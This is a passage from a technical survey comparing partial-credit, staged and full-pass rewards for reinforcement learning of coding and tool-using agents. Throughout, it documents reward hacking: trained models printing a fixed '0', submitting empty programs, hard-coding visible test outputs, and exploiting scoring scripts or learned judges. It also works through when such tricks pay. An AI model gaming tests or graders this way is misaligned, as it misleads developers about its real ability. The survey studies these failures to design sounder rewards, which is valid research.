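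*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to program in languages with little public code, such as Lua, Fortran and OCaml. Its runs normally used the full-pass reward. In two extra runs with Qwen3-4B and Lua, a program also earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but gave a wrong answer. The scores below count only programs that passed every test.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
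|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | |
| Full-pass | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, run 1 | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, run 2 | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The models trained with partial credit still improved on LiveCodeBench, and chance could explain much of their deficit there. Two other full-pass runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so the better partial-credit run was within the normal range for full-pass runs. The gap of 9 to 11 points on the Codeforces problems is harder to attribute to chance, although only one full-pass run has a published score on them.

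The cause is fairly clear from the models' answers. During training, the total reward from the 0.2 partial credit grew faster than the total from full solutions. The models often introduced a "draft" answer, then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Some programs were empty, since an empty program also finishes without an error. When the team gave credit for passing only the example tests shown in the problem, models copied the expected outputs into their code.

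Partial credit may not have been necessary. In Fortran, Qwen3-4B initially passed every test in only 158 of about 172,000 attempts, or 0.09%. With 128 attempts per training step, that is about one success every eight or nine steps. Rewarding only full passes still raised the model's LiveCodeBench score in Fortran from about 0% to 15%. The training prompts included tips on Fortran, but the final test prompts did not.

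### When printing "0" pays better than trying

Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p, and a share c of honest failures crash and earn nothing. The other failures run, give a wrong answer and earn a. The average reward for trying is

p + (1 − p)(1 − c)a

Printing "0" earns a every time, ignoring the rare problems where it is the right answer. Trying and printing "0" pay equally well when

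p = ac / (1 − a(1 − c))

The table shows this break-even success rate for different rewards and crash rates.

| Reward for running (a) | 10% of failures crash | 50% crash | All crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50% |

If code that runs earns 0.2 and failed attempts always crash, trying to solve a problem earns more on average than printing "0" only when the model solves that problem more than 20% of the time. If failed attempts never crash, printing "0" has no advantage, because a wrong answer also earns 0.2.

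GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a model's average success rate can hide this incentive. On a problem that the model solves half the time, real attempts earn more on average than printing "0", even if every failed attempt crashes. If the model never solves the problem, printing "0" earns more on average as long as real attempts sometimes crash. Printing "0" on a problem that the model can't solve does no harm by itself, but the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so the habit can spread to problems that the model could have solved.

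A serious attempt that never crashes earns at least 0.2 and occasionally 1, so it is a better strategy than printing "0". But writing error-free Lua is much harder to learn than writing a one-line program. And once every attempt in a group runs but gives a wrong answer, they all earn 0.2, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal from the reward. A pass-rate reward could still favour an attempt that got some of the outputs right.

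Making the partial reward smaller helps less than one would expect from the table, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the change in any group without a full solution. The smaller reward helps genuine attempts to solve the task only in groups where at least one of them succeeds.

### Credit for each step of a machine-learning program

Partial credit is harder to game if it depends on work the program has to do. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tried this on contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make predictions from data. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-3B, had to write a program that loads the data, trains a predictive model and saves its predictions.

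Before each program ran, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B added print statements such as "loaded data" and "trained model" after the relevant steps. A failed program received −10, plus 0.1 for each of these messages it printed. A program with valid predictions received its contest score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

The copy that added the messages received no training, so it could not learn to add false ones. If the agent had added them itself, it could have learned to print "trained model" without training anything. However, the scoring script appears to search everything the program prints, so the agent could still earn credit by printing the right phrase itself. The agent's basic instructions don't contain these phrases, but it may see them when it is given an earlier program's output and asked to improve on that program.

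The small size of the credit also discourages faking the messages. A program that prints all seven messages listed in the instructions and then fails earns −9.3, which is 0.7 points more than a complete failure. Valid predictions with a contest score of 0 earn 10 points more than a complete failure. Even if honest failures earned no credit, faking the messages would therefore earn more on average than trying only if the agent produced valid predictions less than 7% of the time.

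Yang and colleagues show the effect of partial credit only in graphs for three contests and give no average. Scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with partial credit. One run in a contest about photographs of diseased plants never produced a valid program, and they saw such failures more often without partial credit.

The paper's more prominent results don't isolate the effect of the messages. The trained agent's best attempts beat a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average across 12 contests, which reflects the whole training method. An 8% gain came from asking the agent to improve earlier solutions half the time. The researchers also chose contests in which the untrained model produced at least one valid program in 128 attempts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the messages could help a model whose attempts all score zero at first.

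An agent can also find a shortcut without partial credit. One contest asks for the phrase in a tweet that conveys the tweet's sentiment. An agent trained only on the contest score used no machine learning. It wrote out the contest's formula for word overlap and searched each test tweet for the phrase that scored best.

### A ladder from valid syntax to passing tests

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a longer series of rewards for Python programs:

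| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4·k/T |

The reward for printing targets a common failure. About a quarter of the failed programs in the paper's benchmark produced no output, typically because they calculated a result and never printed it. Adding the missing print statement is real progress, but a program that only prints "0" earns the same reward of 0.6.

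Their figures allow a rough estimate of the incentive to print "0" instead of attempting the problem. About 60% of failures gave wrong output, 25% gave none, and 15% crashed, timed out or ran out of memory. If a crash, timeout or memory failure earns 0.2, a failed real attempt earns about 0.49 on average, leaving aside credit for individual tests. A real attempt then earns more on average than printing "0" only on problems that the model solves more than about 22% of the time. The best model in the benchmark, with 6.7 billion parameters, solved 14.3% of the problems.

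Sijwali and Saha trained a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and tested it on 20 problems. After supervised training on example solutions, it wrote valid Python for nine problems and passed no tests. Two reinforcement learning runs lowered the number of valid programs to three and five. A third run, continued from one of these, raised the number to twelve, and one program passed at least one test.

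One program is not enough to show that the ladder worked, and no run used a full-pass reward for comparison. Sijwali and Saha call the experiment a pilot and plan larger tests that include this comparison. The total reward also included a security score, but every program passed the security scan, so this score did not affect the test results.

Their published average rewards don't show whether the model was moving up the partial-credit ladder either. The total reward weights the ladder at 0.6 and security at 0.4, so with twelve valid programs out of 20, the average should be at least 0.47. The reported average is 0.41, which suggests that they calculated it from a different score.

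### Why DeepCoder used only full-pass rewards

In April 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues from the Agentica project and Together AI released DeepCoder, an open programming model with 14 billion parameters. They rejected partial credit from the start. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says this was to avoid "reward hacking", which means earning reward without doing the intended task. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, they worried that a model might print memorised answers to public tests or handle only simple edge cases.

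A program earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test selected for the problem. When a problem had many tests, the DeepCoder team used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. This makes guessing much less likely to earn the reward, because a program that always prints "no" passes only if "no" is the correct output for all 15 tests.

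Training raised the LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%, so the full-pass reward worked for this model. But DeepCoder started from a model that already solved more than half of the benchmark, and Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* describes filtering some of the training problems by difficulty beforehand. Both conditions favour a sparse reward. The result doesn't show that partial credit would have led to cheating, or that a full-pass reward would have worked on problems the model never solved.

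According to Together AI, the developers kept the same rule for DeepSWE-Preview, a later agent that edits software projects.

### Hard-coded answers under a pass-rate reward

The DeepCoder team had reason to worry about memorised answers. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a pass-rate reward, then manually inspected 700 of one trained model's answers to LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty answers (8.6%) involved cheating. In 56, the program had example inputs and outputs written into it, and the other four produced a constant or a similarly empty guess.

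Fifty-nine of the 60 programs failed all the benchmark's hidden tests, and the other one also contained a correct general solution, so cheating did little to inflate the reported scores. It could still have earned reward during training. If two of a problem's 20 scored tests are examples from its description, a program that copies their answers is guaranteed a pass rate of 0.1. That program gets the largest advantage if every other program in its group scores zero.

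A genuine attempt at a problem usually passes the visible examples too, so copying them mainly increases the reward when the model has no working approach. This may be why copying did less visible damage here than printing "0" did in Lua. The 14-billion-parameter model already scored 59.1% on these problems before reinforcement learning and 63.4% afterwards, so genuine attempts earned high rewards on many problems. Leaving the visible examples out of the scored tests would remove the reward for copying them.

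Wu and colleagues write that this behaviour appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning. But they don't give a count from before training, and they didn't train a matching model on the full-pass reward, so the 8.6% can't be attributed entirely to the pass-rate reward.

### Would a later switch remove the habit?

No one appears to have published an experiment that counts hard-coded or fixed-output programs before and after a switch to the full-pass reward. In principle, the switch should help, because a program that prints "0" then earns nothing on almost every problem. But training makes that program less likely only when another attempt in its group succeeds.

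How quickly the habit disappears depends on how many real attempts at the task remain. Suppose real attempts succeed 5% of the time. If every attempt is real, about 81% of groups of 32 contain a success. If the warm-up has left only one real attempt in ten, the overall success rate is 0.5%, and only about 15% of groups contain a success. The model could still recover, but much more slowly at first. If no real attempts remain, the full-pass reward has no successes to reinforce.

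The closest evidence comes from *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with rewards for correct formatting, valid syntax and test results, either added together or introduced in that order. When the rewards were introduced in order, a model moved to the next one once its recent average on the current reward passed a threshold. The table shows scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, for a threshold of 0.8.

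| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DiffuCoder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.4% | 65.2% |
| Syntax only | 89.6% | 49.4% |
| Tests only | 91.5% | 59.1% |
| Format, syntax and tests together | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Format, then syntax, then tests | 90.2% | 61.6% |

DiffuCoder writes a program by repeatedly revising many parts at once, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder writes from left to right. The syntax reward badly hurt DiffuCoder's performance, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking because valid syntax is easy to produce. Introducing the rewards in stages avoided most of the damage, but the model still ended below its starting score. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the staged version did slightly worse than the test reward alone.

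These scores don't show whether DiffuCoder learned a trick during the syntax stage or lost one during the test stage. The rule for changing stages can't detect one either, because a model that always prints "0" has a perfect syntax score and would move to the test stage immediately. A direct answer would come from inspecting samples by hand just before the switch and some time after it, much as Wu and colleagues did at the end of training.

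## Travel-planning agents: a staged reward against three fixed ones

Ouyang and colleagues introduced their rewards in stages on short programs. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tried staging on trip planning, a longer task that takes about nine tool calls. They trained agents with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared the staged reward with three fixed ones. The staged reward performed best for the two smaller agents and worst for the largest. They conclude that only small models need staging, but most of the gaps are too small to support this. An earlier study of the same task suggests that the success rate before reinforcement learning matters more than model size.

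### A trip that breaks no rules

The task comes from *TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests. One of the harder requests is for a seven-day trip for two from Albuquerque through three Texas cities, without flights, on a budget of $5,000 and with rooms that allow smoking. The agent has six tools for looking up cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a database of nearly four million records. It then writes a day-by-day plan.

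A program checks the plan against two sets of rules. The first is eight commonsense rules that apply to every request without being stated in it. For example, every hotel must exist in the database, no restaurant may appear twice, and a stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. The second is the hard constraints, which come from the request and can cover the budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Easy requests typically set only a budget.

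A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint. GPT-4 produced a successful plan for 0.6% of requests when the benchmark came out. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 21.2% for GPT-5.

### Four ways to score a plan

Wu and colleagues compute five scores for each plan. The first two are the share of commonsense rules and the share of hard constraints that the plan satisfies. The third is 1 if the plan satisfies every commonsense rule and 0 otherwise, and the fourth is the same for hard constraints. The fifth is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 otherwise. The dense sum adds all five scores, the semi-sparse reward adds the last three, and the success-only reward, which is this task's full-pass reward, uses only the fifth.

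For a request with a budget and one room rule, the rewards look like this:

| Plan | Dense sum | Semi-sparse | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a restaurant and exceeds the budget | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceeds the budget | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeats a restaurant | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfies everything | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The dense sum penalizes near misses much more than a pass rate would. One repeated restaurant lowers the reward by 2.125 of the 5 points, or 42%, whereas it would lower it by 10% if the reward were the share of all ten requirements met.

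Suppose an agent can choose between a safe approach that always repeats one restaurant and a risky one that either succeeds or earns nothing. The risky approach earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time under a pass rate over the ten requirements, more than 57.5% under the dense sum, or more than 33% under the semi-sparse reward. Under the success-only reward, any chance of success is enough.

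The staged reward moves through these last three in order. Training made five passes through 1,000 requests, with 32 requests per step. According to the paper's appendix, the agent received the dense sum for two passes, the semi-sparse reward for two and the success-only reward for one. That is roughly 62, 62 and 31 steps.

Wu and colleagues took the idea from Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100, 300 and 100 steps in the three stages, and one with 32 billion for 50, 350 and 100. Zhu and colleagues shortened the dense stage for the larger model because it had done well when rewarded for success alone. Both groups switched stages at fixed times and rewarded only success in the last fifth of training.

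### Supervised fine-tuning as a way off zero

Wu and colleagues' agents had already left the all-zero region when reinforcement learning began. The original 1.5B and 3B models solved none of the 1,000 test requests, and the 7B model solved about one. The researchers had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, attempt 5,000 artificial requests, then kept 1,198 successful attempts and trained the small models to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning raised the success rates to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%, respectively.

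With eight attempts per request, those rates are high enough for the success-only reward to work from the first step. If all requests were equally hard, about 44% of the 1.5B model's groups would contain a success, compared with 65% for the 3B model and 83% for the 7B model. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true shares are probably lower, but even the smallest model should have had several useful groups in every step. The original 7B model, at its rate of 0.1%, would have succeeded about once every four steps.

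Fine-tuning raised these models' success rates much further above zero than the warm-up did for the model on the HAS puzzles. But fine-tuning requires successful examples to imitate. Here they came from a model that already solved about a fifth of the requests. A developer whose task no available model can solve would have to find examples elsewhere.

Training on easy requests also helped. With the staged reward, Wu and colleagues' 3B model reached 25.9% when trained only on hard requests, 45.3% when trained only on easy ones, and 49.9% when trained on a mixture. The dense first stage did not make up for the lack of easy requests, much as step scores on the ten-arm star graphs could not replace training on easier graphs.

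### How large are the gaps?

The table shows success rates on the 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Then dense sum | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Then semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Then success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Then staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

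Reinforcement learning clearly worked with every reward. The differences between rewards are much smaller. A success rate p measured on n requests has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about 1.5 points for each trained agent here. For the gap between two agents, the errors combine to about 2.1 or 2.2 points if the results are independent. The agents faced the same requests, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller.

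| Gap in points | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged minus success only | +1.1 | +3.3 | −3.9 |
| Staged minus dense sum | +1.8 | +2.9 | −5.8 |
| Staged minus semi-sparse | +4.8 | +1.7 | −1.9 |

At 1.5B, the staged reward's lead over rewarding success alone is smaller than the error on a single figure. The gaps between these two rewards at 3B and 7B are larger than that error, but less than twice the error on a difference, the usual minimum for taking a gap seriously. Only the dense sum's lead over staging at 7B and staging's lead over the semi-sparse reward at 1.5B exceed that minimum. Four rewards and three model sizes allow eighteen comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one gap that large.

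Results also vary between training runs, and Wu and colleagues report only one result per reward and model size. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the same family Wu and colleagues used, for a similar number of steps on simulated housework and online shopping. With ordinary GRPO, success rates across three seeds had standard deviations of 3.7 to 7.1 points. If travel planning varies as much, two runs with identical rewards would typically end 4 to 8 points apart, and none of the gaps in the table could be distinguished from that variation.

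### Size or starting point?

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by model size. They argue that small models have difficulty learning which of many steps led to success, so they need a reward that gradually becomes stricter. In their account, the 7B model can learn directly from the detailed feedback in the dense sum, and switching rewards only hinders it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) repeats this as a general finding about agents.

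The success-only reward came second at 1.5B, slightly ahead of the dense sum, although it should have come last there if small models struggle to learn from success alone. The 1.5B agent started slowly on this reward and never earned credit for an individual rule, but by the end it followed 93.9% of the commonsense rules, up from 65.9% after fine-tuning. With the dense sum it followed 95.1%. The benefit of staging over success alone was also larger at 3B than at 1.5B, whereas it should shrink steadily as models grow if small models have this difficulty.

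They also note that the success-only reward never came first, and infer that rewarding outcomes alone is not enough. Even if all four rewards were equally good, a given one would have a 42% chance of not coming first at any of the three sizes.

The results from Zhu and colleagues are a better test because they skipped supervised fine-tuning and repeated every run five times. These are average success rates after 500 steps, with 95% confidence intervals:

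| Reward | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense sum | 39.9 ± 4.3% | 42.3 ± 8.0% |
| Semi-sparse | 13.3 ± 23.2% | 44.1 ± 9.4% |
| Success only | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 44.3 ± 14.1% |
| Staged | 27.1 ± 12.6% | 47.0 ± 6.9% |

Here the smaller model did best with the dense sum, and the larger one had its highest average with staging, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. The differences at 32B are well within the noise. The dense sum's advantage over staging is more convincing at 8B, although the intervals overlap slightly. The 7B model in the later study also did better with the dense sum than with staging, so the two studies have similar results for models of roughly this size, although only one classifies them as small.

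The success-only results track the models' starting success rates much more closely than their sizes. All five 8B runs collapsed, while the 1.5B model learned well from the same reward after fine-tuning had raised its success rate to 6.9%. Even a starting rate of 0.6% was enough for the 32B model, which would have produced about three successes every four steps at 128 attempts per step.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) finds a similar dependence in a much simpler task, in which an agent learns to intercept a target. Starting with easier versions of the task added little when useful rewards were frequent, but could be necessary when they were rare. In the later travel study, fine-tuning had already made successes frequent for all three agents, so staging could add little. The two-stage run on LeetCode and LiveCodeBench also had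 no visible benefit, and its model could solve some problems from the start.

Model size may still matter. When Wu and colleagues replaced GRPO with two algorithms designed to explore more, the 1.5B model improved from 30.1% to about 37%, but the 7B model got worse. But their larger models also started with higher success rates, so the effects of size and starting success rate can't be separated. Fine-tuning a 7B model on fewer examples, so that it also starts at 7%, would help separate them.

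The 8B results also show that partial credit can itself be zero for every attempt. Zhu and colleagues gave no credit to a plan in the wrong format, and the original model produced no valid plans in the test. Training with the dense sum could begin only because some attempts were in the right format, probably because training sampled answers more randomly than the test did. In runs of up to 3,000 steps, the 8B model's success rate then rose to 56.4%, with no sign of the early saturation seen on the HAS puzzles. One likely reason is that the dense sum, unlike a pure pass rate, includes the full-pass reward.

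### Answering questions instead of planning trips

Wu and colleagues also tested the agents on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search as the only tool. None of the agents had trained on these questions.

| Average accuracy | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Then dense sum | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Then semi-sparse | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
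| Then success only | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Then staged | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The staged agent, which trained on the three fixed rewards in turn, scored below all three single-reward agents at 1.5B parameters and above all three at 3B. This reversal is hard to explain by the rewards themselves, since the staged agent used the same three as the others. Variation between runs would explain it more easily than staging hurting the smaller model and helping the larger one.

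The researchers draw a different lesson from the 7B results, where the dense sum gave the best travel planner but lowered question-answering accuracy by 5.2 points. They attribute the drop to overfitting caused by very detailed rewards. But the success-only reward, the least detailed, also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points. The semi-sparse reward ranked most consistently, placing first at two model sizes and second at the other. It is a reasonable choice for a developer who cares about other tasks, though one run per cell is thin evidence.

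### A learned judge for coding agents

A travel plan is easy to score in parts because a program can check each rule. The individual steps of work on a large software project have no such rules, so *FLARE* (2026) trains a language model with 4 billion parameters to judge each step as safe, a trivial error or a critical error. Safe steps add to the score and errors subtract from it, with larger penalties for repeating the same kind of error. *FLARE* adds the average over all steps to the ordinary reward, which is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing.

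The comparison used the same starting model, data and number of attempts for both rewards. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Pass or fail only | With the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40% | 60.20% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63% | 31.60% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00% | 44.67% |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05% | 28.50% |
| Average | 37.77% | 41.24% |

The average gain is about 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain is 14 of 500 tasks, less than the standard error of the difference. Improvement on all four benchmarks is more persuasive than improvement on any one, but the results don't include repeated runs. The dense score stayed on throughout, so the experiment shows what it adds to the full-pass reward but doesn't test switching to the full-pass reward alone.

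The judge is informative but far from reliable. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, it scores the successful one higher about 76% of the time. In an audit of 608 of its diagnoses, human experts and a stronger language model found that 6.1% had the wrong severity. The judge's mistakes matter most when every attempt in a group fails, because the pass-or-fail term can't correct them in that case.

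Relying entirely on a learned score is riskier. Liu and colleagues trained a shopping agent only on a dense reward from another language model. The agent's success rate rose and then fell, while the reward kept climbing.

Adding a reward for success isn't always enough to prevent this. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that operates iPhone apps. It earned 1 point for each step a judge approved, plus 10 for finishing the task. An agent that finished in eight good steps would earn 18 points, while one that took 25 good steps and then failed would earn 25. Step credit largely determined which attempts GRPO favoured, so the developers added penalties for wrong actions and failed endings. *FLARE* averages its step scores instead of adding them up, so an agent can't gain simply by taking more steps.

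Liu and colleagues use the dense reward only to find new attempts. They train a copy of the agent on it for three steps, let the copy attempt the task, and replace the dense rewards on those attempts with the actual outcomes. The original agent then learns from a mixture of these attempts and its own, with only the outcomes as reward. Across three seeds, this raised success on the shopping task from 65.1% to 70.6% for the 1.5B model and from 68.5% to 75.0% for the 7B model. When they trained the 1.5B model's copy on outcomes instead of the dense reward, success was 64.1%, which suggests that the gain came from attempts the dense reward helped find.
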